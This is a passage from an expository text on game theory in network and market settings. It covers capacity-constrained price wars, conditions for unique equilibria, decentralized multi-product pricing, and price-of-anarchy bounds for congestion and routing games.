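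In a game with infinitely many strategies, improving moves can continue forever in ever smaller steps, so the argument needs a profile at which the potential reaches its maximum. In the Cournot duopoly where each provider can offer at most 1/2, the potential is q₁ + q₂ − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂, which reaches its maximum when both quantities are 1/3. The argument also depends on players having the same effect on others. A congestion game may have no pure equilibrium when some users add more load than others and each has its own sensitivity to delay.

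### A price war with no pure equilibrium

Now suppose two providers each have capacity for 2/3 of the users. There is one unit of demand, the service costs nothing to supply, and every user has a reservation value of 1, the most that user will pay. Users fill the cheaper provider first, so it sells 2/3 and the more expensive one sells 1/3. If the prices are equal, each provider serves half the users.

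A price above 1 sells nothing, so only prices from 0 to 1 matter. Case by case, Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2006), in *Price and Capacity Competition*, rule out every pair:

- **Both charge 0.** Each earns nothing. If one of them raises its price to 1, its rival fills up, and the 1/3 of users who do not fit pay the full price. The provider earns 1/3.
- **Both charge the same positive price p.** Each earns p/2. By shaving its price slightly, a provider sells 2/3 instead of 1/2 and earns almost 2p/3.
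- **The prices differ.** The cheaper provider sells 2/3 and would still sell 2/3 at any higher price below its rival's. At prices of 0.60 and 0.80, for example, it earns 0.40 and could earn 0.52 by charging 0.78.

The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. The same holds for any two positive capacities that add up to more than the demand, unless each provider can serve the whole market alone. If each provider can, competition drives both prices to zero, as the mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883. If the capacities add up to no more than the demand, both providers charge 1, since neither can take customers from the other.

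Francis Edgeworth saw in the 1890s that capacity limits make prices unstable, and economists now call such models Bertrand–Edgeworth games. Suppose the providers take turns responding to each other, starting from a price of 1. They undercut each other by a cent at a time until the price is close to 0.50. Undercutting then earns about 2/3 × 0.50, or 1/3, which is no better than charging 1 to the leftover third of users. One provider jumps back to 1, the other follows to 0.99, and the cycle starts again. No potential function can exist, because it would have to rise at each step of the cycle and still return to its starting value. Whole-cent prices make the game finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, but there is still no pure one.

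### The mixed equilibrium

With prices on a continuous scale, the mixed equilibrium has a simple formula. Let F(p) be the probability that the rival's price is below p, and suppose that no single price has positive probability. A provider charging p then sells 1/3 with probability F(p) and 2/3 otherwise, so its expected revenue is

p × [2 − F(p)] / 3.

A player mixes only among strategies with equal expected payoffs, so this must be constant over the range of prices in use. A provider charging the top price in that range is certain to be the dearer one and to sell only 1/3, so it might as well charge 1. The top price is therefore 1, the expected revenue is 1/3, and solving p × [2 − F(p)] = 1 gives

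F(p) = 2 − 1/p, for prices from 1/2 to 1.

The probability rises from 0 at p = 1/2 to 1 at p = 1. Charging less than 1/2 would sell 2/3 for certain but earn less than 1/3, so neither provider wants to leave the range. Half of the prices drawn are below 2/3, and the average price is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

This agrees with the general result of Acemoglu and colleagues that the larger provider's expected revenue is the reservation value times the demand its rival cannot serve, which here is 1 × (1 − 2/3) = 1/3. When both providers have the same capacity k, between 1/2 and 1, each expects to earn 1 − k, and the lowest price in use is (1 − k)/k. As k falls towards 1/2, the range of prices shrinks to the monopoly price of 1. As k rises towards 1, the lowest price and the revenue both go to zero, as in Bertrand's price war.

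Providers with unequal capacities price differently. If one can serve 1/2 of the users and the other 3/4, both mix over prices from 2/3 to 1, but the larger provider charges exactly 1 with probability 1/3. It does so because it has more to gain from its captive users, the ones the smaller provider has no room for.

Sales jump when one price passes the other, so payoffs are not continuous, and neither Nash's theorem nor the 1952 theorem proves that such an equilibrium exists in general. In *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 1*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1982) proved that one exists even when payoffs jump, provided that the jumps are confined to a thin set of profiles, such as those with equal prices. The sum of all payoffs must also not drop suddenly below the level it approaches nearby. Roughly speaking, each player must also be able to avoid a loss at a jump by changing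 its strategy slightly in one direction.

Ties in the price war satisfy both requirements. Users who switch providers at a tie pay the same price to either, so total revenue does not change, and a provider that lowers its price slightly earns at least as much as it did at the tie. The condition on the sum excludes cases such as a lone provider whose users pay any price below 1 but leave at exactly 1. Its revenue approaches 1 as its price rises toward 1, then falls to zero at 1, so it has no best strategy, pure or mixed. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar avoid this problem in their proof by having indifferent users buy wherever there is room. They then show that a mixed equilibrium exists for every network in their model, whatever its capacities and delays.

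Dasgupta and Maskin applied the theorem to the Bertrand–Edgeworth duopoly. *The Existence of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in a Price-Setting Oligopoly with Convex Costs* (Dixon, 1984) extended the result to any number of identical firms whose costs rise at least in proportion to output.

### How delay restores or destroys a pure equilibrium

Capacity limits are an extreme form of congestion, with no delay until the service is full and no room after that. If delay instead rises gradually with use, the jump disappears. Suppose that each service has a delay of x/2 when a fraction x of users chooses it. Users spread out until price plus delay is the same at both providers, so provider 1 attracts a fraction 1/2 + p₂ − p₁ of them. A price cut of one cent now gains 1% of users, while in the price war the same cut from equal prices gains a sixth of the market.

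Provider 1's revenue is p₁(1/2 + p₂ − p₁), which has a single peak at p₁ = (1/2 + p₂)/2. By symmetry, both providers charge 1/2 in equilibrium. Each user waits 1/4, so their total cost is 3/4, below the reservation value of 1.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar prove that a pure price equilibrium exists whenever providers compete over parallel links and each link's delay is proportional to its traffic. The proof uses a version of the fixed-point argument, which works because linear delays make the best responses convex and free of sudden breaks. If at least two rival providers have links with no delay, the Bertrand outcome applies and they charge nothing for those links.

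An equilibrium may not exist if even one link's delay function has a kink. In a counterexample from the same paper, provider 1's link never has any delay. Provider 2's link has none up to a load δ above 1/2, and beyond that its delay rises linearly and very steeply. If the rise is steep enough, then at every pair of prices at least one provider can gain by changing its price. For example, if provider 2 charges less, users join its link until the delay offsets the lower price, so it can raise its price and lose almost no users.

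Smooth delays can have the same effect if they are convex enough. Suppose the delay at each provider is (3x/2)²⁰. At a load of 1/2 this is only 0.003, but at 2/3 it reaches 1, so the service behaves almost as if it had a capacity of 2/3. Payoffs are now continuous. When users split evenly and bear a total cost below 1, a small price change is unprofitable for both providers only if each charges about 0.13 and earns 0.06. But a provider that raised its price to nearly 1 would keep about a third of the users, who would rather pay than join an overloaded rival, and would earn about 0.34. Its revenue has two peaks, one at a price near its rival's and another near the reservation value, so it is not quasi-concave. No other prices form an equilibrium either, because undercutting is profitable if both providers charge almost 1, and an uneven split would leave at least one of them wanting to change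 its price.

### Measuring efficiency without a pure equilibrium

When only mixed equilibria exist, the ratio for pure equilibria is undefined, but the loss can be measured in other ways, such as dividing the expected surplus in the mixed equilibrium by the best surplus. In the price war with fixed capacities, this ratio is 1. Every price the providers draw is at most 1, so everyone buys, and no one waits. The random prices only move money between users and providers.

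That changes if queues enforce the capacity limit. In the limit as delay beyond a load of 2/3 becomes infinitely steep, the providers still draw their prices from the same distribution, but users now crowd towards the cheaper provider until the delay there cancels the price difference. In the worst draw, with prices of 1/2 and 1, two thirds of the users each suffer a delay worth 1/2, so the equilibrium achieves 67% of the best surplus. Averaged over all draws, the price gap is about 0.16 and the equilibrium achieves about 89% of the best surplus.

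Acemoglu and Ozdaglar define both measures and apply them to their counterexample. As the delay beyond δ becomes infinitely steep, the worst draw achieves a fraction 1 − δ² of the best surplus, which approaches zero as δ approaches 1. The average is lowest, at about 0.84, when δ is near 0.8. That is just above 5/6, the bound they prove for pure equilibria. They conjecture that 5/6 is also the lowest possible average, but could not prove it.

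The average efficiency loss is more informative if providers draw new prices many times, and the loss from the worst draw matters more if prices are hard to change. Both measures assume that each provider commits to a price before seeing its rival's. Once the prices are public, the cheaper provider always wishes it had charged more, so a market where firms can respond within minutes may look more like Edgeworth's cycle than like independent draws.

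Another option is to relax the definition of equilibrium and accept a profile from which no player can gain more than some small amount. The price war has no such profile. Its most stable pair of prices is 1/2 and 1/2, at which each provider earns 1/4. Either could earn up to 1/3, a third more, by undercutting slightly or by raising its price to 1. Only providers with large costs of changing prices would stay there.

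## When the equilibrium is unique

If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is both the worst and the best, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. The same is true of a class of games that each have one equilibrium. Uniqueness also removes the question of which equilibrium the players will reach, which arises in the standards game because both providers may settle on A or both on B. According to *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009), uniqueness matters for predicting a network's state and for whether players' adjustments converge, but there are few general results about it.

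The existence theorems of the previous section do not guarantee that an equilibrium is unique. In the standards game, each provider can choose any probability of adopting A, and its expected payoff is linear in that probability. The game therefore meets all three conditions of the 1952 theorem, yet it has three equilibria. Uniqueness usually requires a limit on how strongly the players affect one another.

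### Rosen's condition

The best-known limit comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. It applies when strategy sets are compact and convex and each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own strategy. Suppose each player i chooses a number xᵢ. Let gᵢ(x) be the player's marginal payoff at the profile x, meaning the rate at which its payoff rises as it raises xᵢ alone. The game is diagonally strictly concave if there are positive weights rᵢ such that, for any two different profiles x and y,

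Σ rᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) < 0.

With one player, this means the marginal payoff falls as the strategy rises, which is ordinary strict concavity. When several players move at once, some marginal payoffs may rise in the direction of the move, provided the others fall enough to outweigh those increases.

Such a game has at most one equilibrium, and the proof takes a few lines. Sakos (2025) proves this under a slightly stronger condition in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*. Suppose x and y are both equilibria.

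- At x, player i cannot gain by moving towards yᵢ, so gᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0.
- At y, player i cannot gain by moving towards xᵢ, so gᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0.
- Adding the two gives (xᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) ≥ 0.

This holds for every player, so the weighted sum is at least zero, which contradicts the condition. Mixed strategies add no further equilibria, because the condition makes each payoff strictly concave in the player's own strategy. Each player therefore has a single best response even when rivals randomize.

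The linear Cournot game passes the test. Provider i earns qᵢ(1 − Q), where Q is total output, so its marginal profit is 1 − Q − qᵢ. Let dᵢ be the difference between provider i's quantities in two profiles, and let D be the sum of these differences. The marginal profits then differ by −D − dᵢ, and with equal weights the sum is

Σ dᵢ(−D − dᵢ) = −D² − Σ dᵢ²,

which is negative unless the profiles are identical. The calculation works for any number of providers. It also works if they have different constant unit costs, because the costs cancel when one marginal profit is subtracted from the other.

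Uniqueness here assumes that the price keeps falling along the line 1 − Q, even below zero. If the price instead stops at zero and each provider can offer a full unit, there is a second equilibrium in which both do so, because neither can raise the price above zero by cutting back alone. Everybody gets the service, so the price of stability becomes 1, while the equilibrium where each offers 1/3 still achieves only 8/9 of the maximum welfare. Rosen's theorem does not apply because profits are only quasi-concave when the price stops at zero. Any positive cost per unit removes the extra equilibrium, since a provider would lose money by producing at a price of zero.

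The weights matter when one provider affects the other much more than the reverse. Suppose a small provider's marginal payoff is 1 − x₁ + 3x₂ and a large provider's is 1 − x₂. The large provider always chooses 1, so the small one always chooses 4, and the equilibrium is unique. With equal weights the condition fails, because if both strategies rise by 1, the marginal payoffs change by +2 and −1, and their sum is positive. With weights of 1 and 4, the sum for strategy changes d₁ and d₂ is −d₁² + 3d₁d₂ − 4d₂², which is negative unless both changes are zero.

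Rosen's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Sakos shows that in rock-paper-scissors, which has only one equilibrium, the sum is exactly zero for every pair of mixed profiles. A sum of zero does not guarantee uniqueness, however, because it also occurs in a game where every payoff is zero and every profile is an equilibrium. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends the condition to further games, including one in which users bid for a shared resource. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) still uses the original condition, verifying the inequality with all weights equal to one and then taking existence and uniqueness directly from Rosen's theorems.

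### A potential with a single peak

Some games have a potential function whose slope in each player's direction equals that player's marginal payoff. If the potential is differentiable and strictly concave, and the strategy sets are convex, the game has at most one equilibrium. At an equilibrium no player can gain by a small move alone, so the potential does not rise in any single player's direction. Because it is differentiable, it does not rise in any combination of those directions. A concave function with no uphill direction is at its maximum, so every equilibrium maximizes the potential. A strictly concave function cannot have two maxima on a convex set, since it would be higher halfway between them.

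The Cournot duopoly's potential is strictly concave, so its peak at (1/3, 1/3) is the only equilibrium. The standards game's potential has two separate peaks, one where both providers choose A and a lower one where both choose B.

A game with a strictly concave potential can have more than one equilibrium if the potential is not differentiable. Suppose two providers supply complementary parts of a service, each choosing a quality between 0 and 1, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Each provider's revenue is the lower of the two qualities, and its cost is a quarter of the square of its own quality. The potential is the lower quality minus both costs, which is strictly concave. Any pair of equal qualities is an equilibrium, because a provider that raised its quality alone would increase its cost but not its revenue, and one that lowered it would lose more revenue than it saved.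 The providers' joint payoff is 0 if both choose 0 and reaches its maximum of 3/2 if both choose 1, so the price of anarchy is 0 and the price of stability is 1.

A game with a differentiable, strictly concave potential also satisfies Rosen's condition with equal weights, so the potential argument covers fewer games. However, it reduces finding an equilibrium to maximizing a single function. The same argument, with a minimum in place of a maximum, applies to users choosing among congested services. For given prices, the users' potential is strictly convex if every delay rises strictly with traffic, so the Wardrop equilibrium is unique.

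### Best responses that contract

A third argument uses best responses. The distance between two profiles is the largest change in any one player's strategy. Suppose that, for some fixed κ below 1, the best responses to any two profiles are at most κ times as far apart as the profiles themselves. An equilibrium is a best response to itself, so the distance between two equilibria is at most κ times itself and must therefore be zero.

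In the Cournot duopoly, each provider's best response changes by half as much as its rival's quantity, so κ is 1/2. If both providers start at zero and repeatedly respond to each other's last choice, their quantities run 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and the gap from 1/3 halves each time.

Diagonal dominance is a simple way to check for contraction. It uses a table with a row for each player, showing how much each player's strategy changes that row's marginal payoff, with the effect of the player's own strategy on the diagonal. If, ignoring signs, the other entries in every row add up to at most κ times the diagonal entry, for some κ below 1, the best responses contract by the factor κ. In the Cournot game the diagonal entry is 2 and every other entry is 1, so the condition holds for two providers but fails for three, where the other entries add up to 2.

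Simultaneous responses can fail to reach equilibrium in the three-provider game, even though Rosen's condition guarantees that it has only one. If all three providers start at zero and respond simultaneously, each offers 1/2. Each then sees its two rivals offering one unit in total and cuts back to zero, and the cycle repeats. If they responded one at a time, each move would raise the potential and the quantities would settle at 1/4 each. Contraction guarantees that simultaneous responses converge as well as that the equilibrium is unique, but it holds in fewer games.

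*Existence and Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium* uses a contraction argument for Cournot markets in general and describes the equilibrium in terms of the firms' marginal costs. This description is convenient when firms spend money at an earlier stage to change those costs.

Kolstad and Mathiesen's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium* gives a test for Cournot markets that is both necessary and sufficient under some regularity conditions. The idea is easiest to see with two providers, by plotting provider 1's best response to provider 2's best response, as in the previous section. The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it crosses downward once more than it crosses upward. If every crossing is downward, there is only one. A crossing is downward if a determinant, calculated from the table of marginal effects for the firms that produce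 something, is positive. In the duopoly the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so the crossing at 1/3 is downward and unique. The test requires checking every equilibrium, whereas a modeler can often check Rosen's condition without finding any.

### Pricing each product separately

A firm with a large catalogue may leave the price of each product to a separate team or algorithm, so its products compete with one another. Chen, Jiang and Jasin (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing*, measure how much revenue the firm loses compared with setting all its prices jointly.

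Expected demand for product i is aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼpⱼ, where pⱼ is the price of product j. The own-price effect bᵢᵢ is negative. The cross-price effect bᵢⱼ (j ≠ i) is positive if the products are substitutes and negative if they are complements, and bᵢⱼ need not equal bⱼᵢ. Whoever controls product i sets pᵢ to maximize revenue from that product alone.

Chen and colleagues assume diagonal dominance in both the rows and the columns of the table of price effects. For some number μ below 1, the total effect of other prices on a product's demand, ignoring signs, is at most μ times the product's own-price effect. The total effect of the product's price on demand for the others obeys the same limit. The best response is

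pᵢ = (aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bᵢⱼpⱼ) / (2|bᵢᵢ|),

so if no other price changes by more than a dollar, the best response changes by at most μ/2 dollars. The best responses therefore contract, and the equilibrium is unique. Contraction alone would allow any μ below 2. The stricter limit is there for the benchmark: if cross-price effects match own-price effects, raising all prices together may not reduce demand at all, and joint revenue then has no maximum.

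At the equilibrium, the firm keeps at least

4(1 − μ)/(2 − μ)²

of the revenue it would earn by pricing jointly. Earlier work had proved this bound for substitutes with symmetric effects, and Chen and colleagues extend it to complements and to asymmetric effects. Two products with demands 1 − p₁ + μp₂ and 1 − p₂ + μp₁ reach it exactly. In equilibrium each has a price of 1/(2 − μ) and sells the same number of units, so it earns 1/(2 − μ)². Under joint pricing each has a price of 1/(2(1 − μ)) and earns 1/(4(1 − μ)). Dividing the first revenue by the second gives the bound.

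The benchmark is the firm's revenue rather than social surplus, which makes a large difference. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that supply costs nothing, with the value to users calculated from the same demand curves.

| μ | Equilibrium price | Joint price | Fraction of joint revenue kept | Fraction of best surplus achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 75.0% |
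| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 5.00 | 33.1% | 99.2% |

Joint pricing would achieve 75% of the maximum surplus in every row. When the substitutes are closer, separate pricing loses the firm more revenue and brings the market closer to the social optimum. A firm would see the last row as a reason to coordinate its prices, and a regulator would see it as a reason to stop independent sellers from doing so.

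The bound can be pessimistic because μ reflects only the most connected product. In one example, a central product interacts with four others that do not interact with each other, and each cross-price effect is 0.15 of the own-price effect. The central product's effects add up to μ = 0.6, which gives a bound of 81.6%. Chen and colleagues use the full table of effects to calculate the exact worst case for that network, which is 96.9%.

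The bound also extends to curved demand if demand is jointly concave in all prices and the dominance condition holds at every price. It then covers every pure equilibrium, even where there may be more than one. Uniqueness requires a separate limit on how strongly other prices affect each product's marginal revenue.

### A unique equilibrium with unbounded loss

A unique equilibrium can still be inefficient. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example, but its payoffs are arbitrary numbers. Harks and Schedel (2020), in *Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects*, find the same problem in a market model. Firms choose a capacity and a price simultaneously, and users then divide themselves among the firms. (If firms commit to capacity first and set prices afterwards, a market can have a continuum of equilibria.) A fixed unit mass of users must be served, however high the prices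 and delays. Firm i's delay is aᵢxᵢ/zᵢ + bᵢ, where xᵢ is its share of the users and zᵢ its capacity. Each unit of capacity costs γᵢ, and the price cannot exceed a cap Cᵢ.

None of the three arguments above applies directly, because a firm's profit need not be quasi-concave in its capacity and price. A firm may not even have a best response. If its rivals build nothing, it can serve everyone with any positive capacity, so it always prefers to build a little less. But if it builds nothing, it gets no users. Harks and Schedel prove that an equilibrium still exists and is essentially unique, meaning that two equilibria can differ only in the prices set by firms that build nothing.

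The uniqueness proof reduces an equilibrium to one number, K, the price plus delay that every user bears. Firm i's effective capacity is defined as zᵢ/aᵢ. For each active firm, the rivals' share of total effective capacity is a strictly decreasing function of K. With m active firms, these shares must add up to m − 1, because each firm's capacity is counted once for each of its m − 1 rivals. Their sum is also strictly decreasing in K, so it equals m − 1 at only one value of K, which determines every active firm's price and capacity. The rest of the proof shows that two different sets of active firms cannot both be in equilibrium.

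The loss appears in a family of two-firm markets indexed by M ≥ 1. Firm 1 has a₁ = γ₁ = C₁ = 1, firm 2 has a₂ = γ₂ = C₂ = M, and neither has a fixed delay. Social cost is total delay plus the cost of building capacity. A planner would have firm 1 build one unit of capacity and serve everyone, for a delay of 1 and a building cost of 1, so the lowest possible social cost is 2 for every M.

In equilibrium both firms charge their caps, and the condition on shares becomes

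1/(K − 1) + M/(K − M) = 1,

so K = M + 1 + √(M² − M + 1), which is always more than 2M. Capacities, users and costs follow from K.

| M | Firm 1's capacity | Firm 1's share of users | Social cost | Multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50.0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 97.2% | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 99.7% | 199.5 | 99.8 |

Harks and Schedel prove that the multiple exceeds M/2, and in the exact solution it is close to M. Each market has only one equilibrium, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, and both are unbounded. The industry body that could recommend standard A in the standards game would have no better equilibrium to recommend here.

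The loss comes from firm 1 building far too little capacity, not from users choosing the wrong provider, since almost everyone uses the efficient firm. When M is 10, doubling firm 1's capacity would cost 0.05 and cut its users' delay from 19.5 to about 10. But firm 1 already charges its price cap, so it cannot charge more for faster service. It would gain only about 0.026 in revenue, from the few users who still go to firm 2, so it does not add the capacity.

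The loss takes a different form when the caps are raised, but it remains. If both caps are too high to matter and M is still 10, the equilibrium formulas give firm 1 the efficient capacity for the users it serves but a price of 19.5. About 35% of users go to firm 2, where delay and capacity together cost 20 per user. Social cost is 8.3, or 4.2 times the optimum, and for large M this multiple grows roughly as M/3. With or without the caps, users cannot leave the market, and their only alternative to firm 1 is M times as costly to provide. A reservation value would limit how much firm 1 could exploit this, because users would go without the service if price and delay together exceeded that value.

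## Bounding the worst equilibrium

Harks and Schedel's market shows that a class of games can have no efficiency guarantee. Many other classes do have one, and most of the proofs start from the fact that, at an equilibrium, no player would gain by switching alone to its strategy in the optimal outcome. This gives one inequality per player. Adding up these inequalities and comparing the sum with the total costs of the two outcomes gives a bound without calculating either outcome.

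### Pigou's two routes

In Pigou's example, one route has a fixed delay of 1, and the other has a delay equal to the fraction of users on it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second route, although an even split would cut total delay from 1 to 3/4, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

The loss arises because users ignore the delay they impose on others. Someone who joins the variable route when x users are already there waits x and adds a total of x to the other users' delay. Another user on that route therefore reduces total delay only while 2x is below 1, but the user gains by joining as long as x is below 1. A fee of 1/2 on the variable route would correct this. With an even split, its users would wait 1/2 and pay 1/2, which together equal the delay of 1 on the other route.

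The fee can be optional. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) studies networks in which users of any link may pay to go ahead of those who do not. If the fee on each link equals the delay that paying users impose on others, every equilibrium is optimal. If the whole network has a single fee, even the best one leaves a ratio of 4/3 in the worst case.

### Every network with affine delays

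If all delays are affine, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size or shape, so a large network can be no worse than Pigou's two routes. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001). Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses give a much shorter proof in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

Let link e have delay aₑx + bₑ when its traffic is x, where aₑ and bₑ are nonnegative. Let fₑ be its traffic at a Wardrop equilibrium, and gₑ its traffic under any other way of routing the same users, such as the optimal one. Total delay at the equilibrium is C(f) = Σ fₑ(aₑfₑ + bₑ), summed over all links, and C(g) is the same expression with g in place of f.

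Suppose first that delays stayed fixed at their equilibrium levels. Every user is already on a quickest route at those delays, so moving everyone to the routes in g could not reduce the total:

C(f) ≤ Σ gₑ(aₑfₑ + bₑ).

The right-hand side is not quite C(g), because it combines the traffic of g with the delays of f. It differs from C(g) by Σ aₑgₑ(fₑ − gₑ). One line of algebra limits each term of that difference:

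g(f − g) = f²/4 − (f/2 − g)² ≤ f²/4.

The total difference is therefore at most a quarter of Σ aₑfₑ², and Σ aₑfₑ² is at most C(f). So C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, which gives C(f) ≤ (4/3)C(g).

The bound cannot be improved because each inequality in this proof is an equality in Pigou's example. Both routes take 1 at equilibrium, so if delays stayed fixed at those values, the optimal routing would have the same total delay as the equilibrium. The variable route has no fixed delay, and the optimum gives it half of its equilibrium traffic. Most networks lose less efficiency. In the earlier road example, 4,000 drivers need 80 minutes each once the instant link opens. A planner would let only 500 use the link and split the rest evenly, for an average of 64.7 minutes, so the ratio is 1.24.

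The same algebra gives a second guarantee. Correa and colleagues prove that with affine delays, the total delay at equilibrium is no more than that of an optimal routing of 5/4 as many users. The bound is again tight in Pigou's example. A planner with 5/4 units of users would put 1/2 on the variable route and 3/4 on the fixed one, for a total delay of 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, which equals the total delay of one unit at equilibrium. For any continuous delay functions that never fall as traffic rises, Roughgarden and Tardos proved the corresponding result with twice as many users, which holds even where the price of anarchy is unbounded.

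### Smooth games

The routing proof used the equilibrium only once, to say that users would not gain by moving to their optimal routes. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, observed that many other proofs have this form and turned it into a definition. Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's cost in the profile s, and C(s) for the sum of all players' costs. Write (sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) for the profile in which player i plays its part of s* while everyone else stays with s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ > 0 and μ < 1, if for every two profiles s and s*

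Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left-hand side adds up the cost each player would incur if it alone switched to its strategy in s*. The profiles in that sum need not occur together. The inequality limits how much the players' current choices can hurt someone who switches.

The bound follows in two steps. Let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the social optimum. Since no player gains by switching, C(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ). By smoothness, this sum is at most λC(s*) + μC(s). Moving the last term to the left gives

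C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

Hoefer (2019), in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, points out that the routing proof shows affine routing is (1, 1/4)-smooth, which bounds the price of anarchy at 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3.

The definition requires the inequality for every profile s, although the proof needs it only at equilibria. The stricter requirement is useful when players randomize, because both steps of the proof still hold after averaging over the random choices. The bound therefore also holds for mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore for players who learn by repeated play. It also covers games that have no pure equilibrium, such as congestion games in which some players add more load than others.

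The bound weakens only gradually if players are not quite at an equilibrium. Suppose each player's cost is at most 1 + ε times the cost it could get by switching. The first step gains a factor of 1 + ε, and the bound becomes (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)), as long as μ(1 + ε) is below 1.

### Finitely many players

A company that sends all its data over one link affects the traffic there much more than a single driver affects traffic on a motorway. A congestion game with finitely many players can model such companies. In the game considered here, each player adds one unit of traffic to every resource it uses, and all delays are affine.

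A player who switches to its optimal strategy may find one more unit of traffic on a resource than was there before, namely its own. If resource e has load xₑ in s, the player's delay there is at most aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ. Exactly xₑ* players use e in the optimum, so

Σ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ xₑ*(aₑ(xₑ + 1) + bₑ).

The next step needs a fact about whole numbers, due to Christodoulou and Koutsoupias. For all non-negative integers y and z,

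y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Multiplying by 3 and collecting terms turns this into 5y² + z² − 3yz − 3y ≥ 0. If y is 0, the left side is z². If y is 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only for z between 1 and 2, so never for an integer z. If y is 2 or more, then for every z it is at least y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

Setting y = xₑ* and z = xₑ on each resource and summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

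Hoefer uses a network of three nodes, u, v and w, to illustrate that the bound is exact. Four links (u to v, u to w, v to w and w to v) each have a delay equal to the number of players using them. Two more links, from v to u and from w to u, have no delay. Each of the first four links has one player who wants to travel from its start to its end. If all four players take their direct links, each has a delay of 1 and the total is 4. The table gives the outcome when each player instead takes the detour through the third node.

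| Player's journey | Detour | Delay on the detour | Delay after switching to the direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| u to v | through w | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| u to w | through v | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| v to w | through u | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| w to v | through u | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

No player gains by switching routes, so this is an equilibrium. Its total delay is 10, or 5/2 times the optimum. Each of the four congestible links carries 1 player in the optimum and 1 or 2 at the equilibrium. These are the loads at which the inequality for whole numbers becomes an equality. All four players are indifferent between their two routes, so a slight preference for direct links would upset this equilibrium.

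The gap between 4/3 and 5/2 comes from the extra unit in z + 1. A user in a continuous flow considering a link counts only its current delay. A player of noticeable size must also count the delay it would add there, so it tolerates a longer delay where it is before switching.

### Steeper delays

Both bounds grow when delays rise faster than in proportion to traffic. For a continuous flow of users, it is enough to change Pigou's variable route so that its delay is xᵈ. Everyone still takes it at equilibrium, and everyone waits 1. A planner would move a few users to the fixed route, and with a high power such as x²⁰ that small change removes most of the delay for everybody else. Minimizing 1 − x + xᵈ⁺¹ gives a total delay of 1 − β, where

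β = d/(d + 1)^(1 + 1/d).

The price of anarchy of this example is 1/(1 − β). Correa and colleagues prove that no network whose delays are polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients has a higher one. Their proof is the one for affine delays with β in place of 1/4.

For finitely many players, the smoothness proof requires constants λ and μ such that y(z + 1)ᵈ ≤ λyᵈ⁺¹ + μzᵈ⁺¹ for all whole numbers y and z. When d = 2, the best pair is λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19, which gives a bound of 115/12 on the price of anarchy. With these constants, the two sides are equal at y = 1 and z = 2 or 3.

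| Highest power of traffic in the delay | Price of anarchy, continuous flow | Price of anarchy, finitely many players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 267.6 |

According to *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020), the flow bound grows in proportion to d/ln d, and the bound for finitely many players grows like d raised to a multiple of d. The second bound grows much faster because one extra player matters more when delays are steep. If two players already share a resource with delay xᵈ, a third multiplies its delay by (3/2)ᵈ, which is 1.5 for d = 1 and about 5 for d = 4, so very bad situations can be stable.

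Neither column predicts the loss in a typical network. Transport planners commonly model road delay with polynomials of degree 4, for which the flow bound is 2.15. Correa and colleagues cite a computational study of realistic road networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15. They attribute much of the difference to the time a trip takes on an empty road, which selfish routing cannot waste. If every link's delay without traffic is at least a fraction η of its delay at equilibrium, the bound improves to

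1/(1 − (1 − η)β).

In 2005 a rush-hour trip in Los Angeles, then the most congested city in the United States, took 1.75 times as long as the same trip on empty roads. If that ratio held on every road, η would be 1/1.75 and the bound would be 1.30. The average ratio for very large American urban areas was 1.48, which would give a bound of 1.21. These bounds are only rough indications, because the theorem requires the condition to hold on each link and the published ratios are city-wide averages.

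### Providers choosing where to operate

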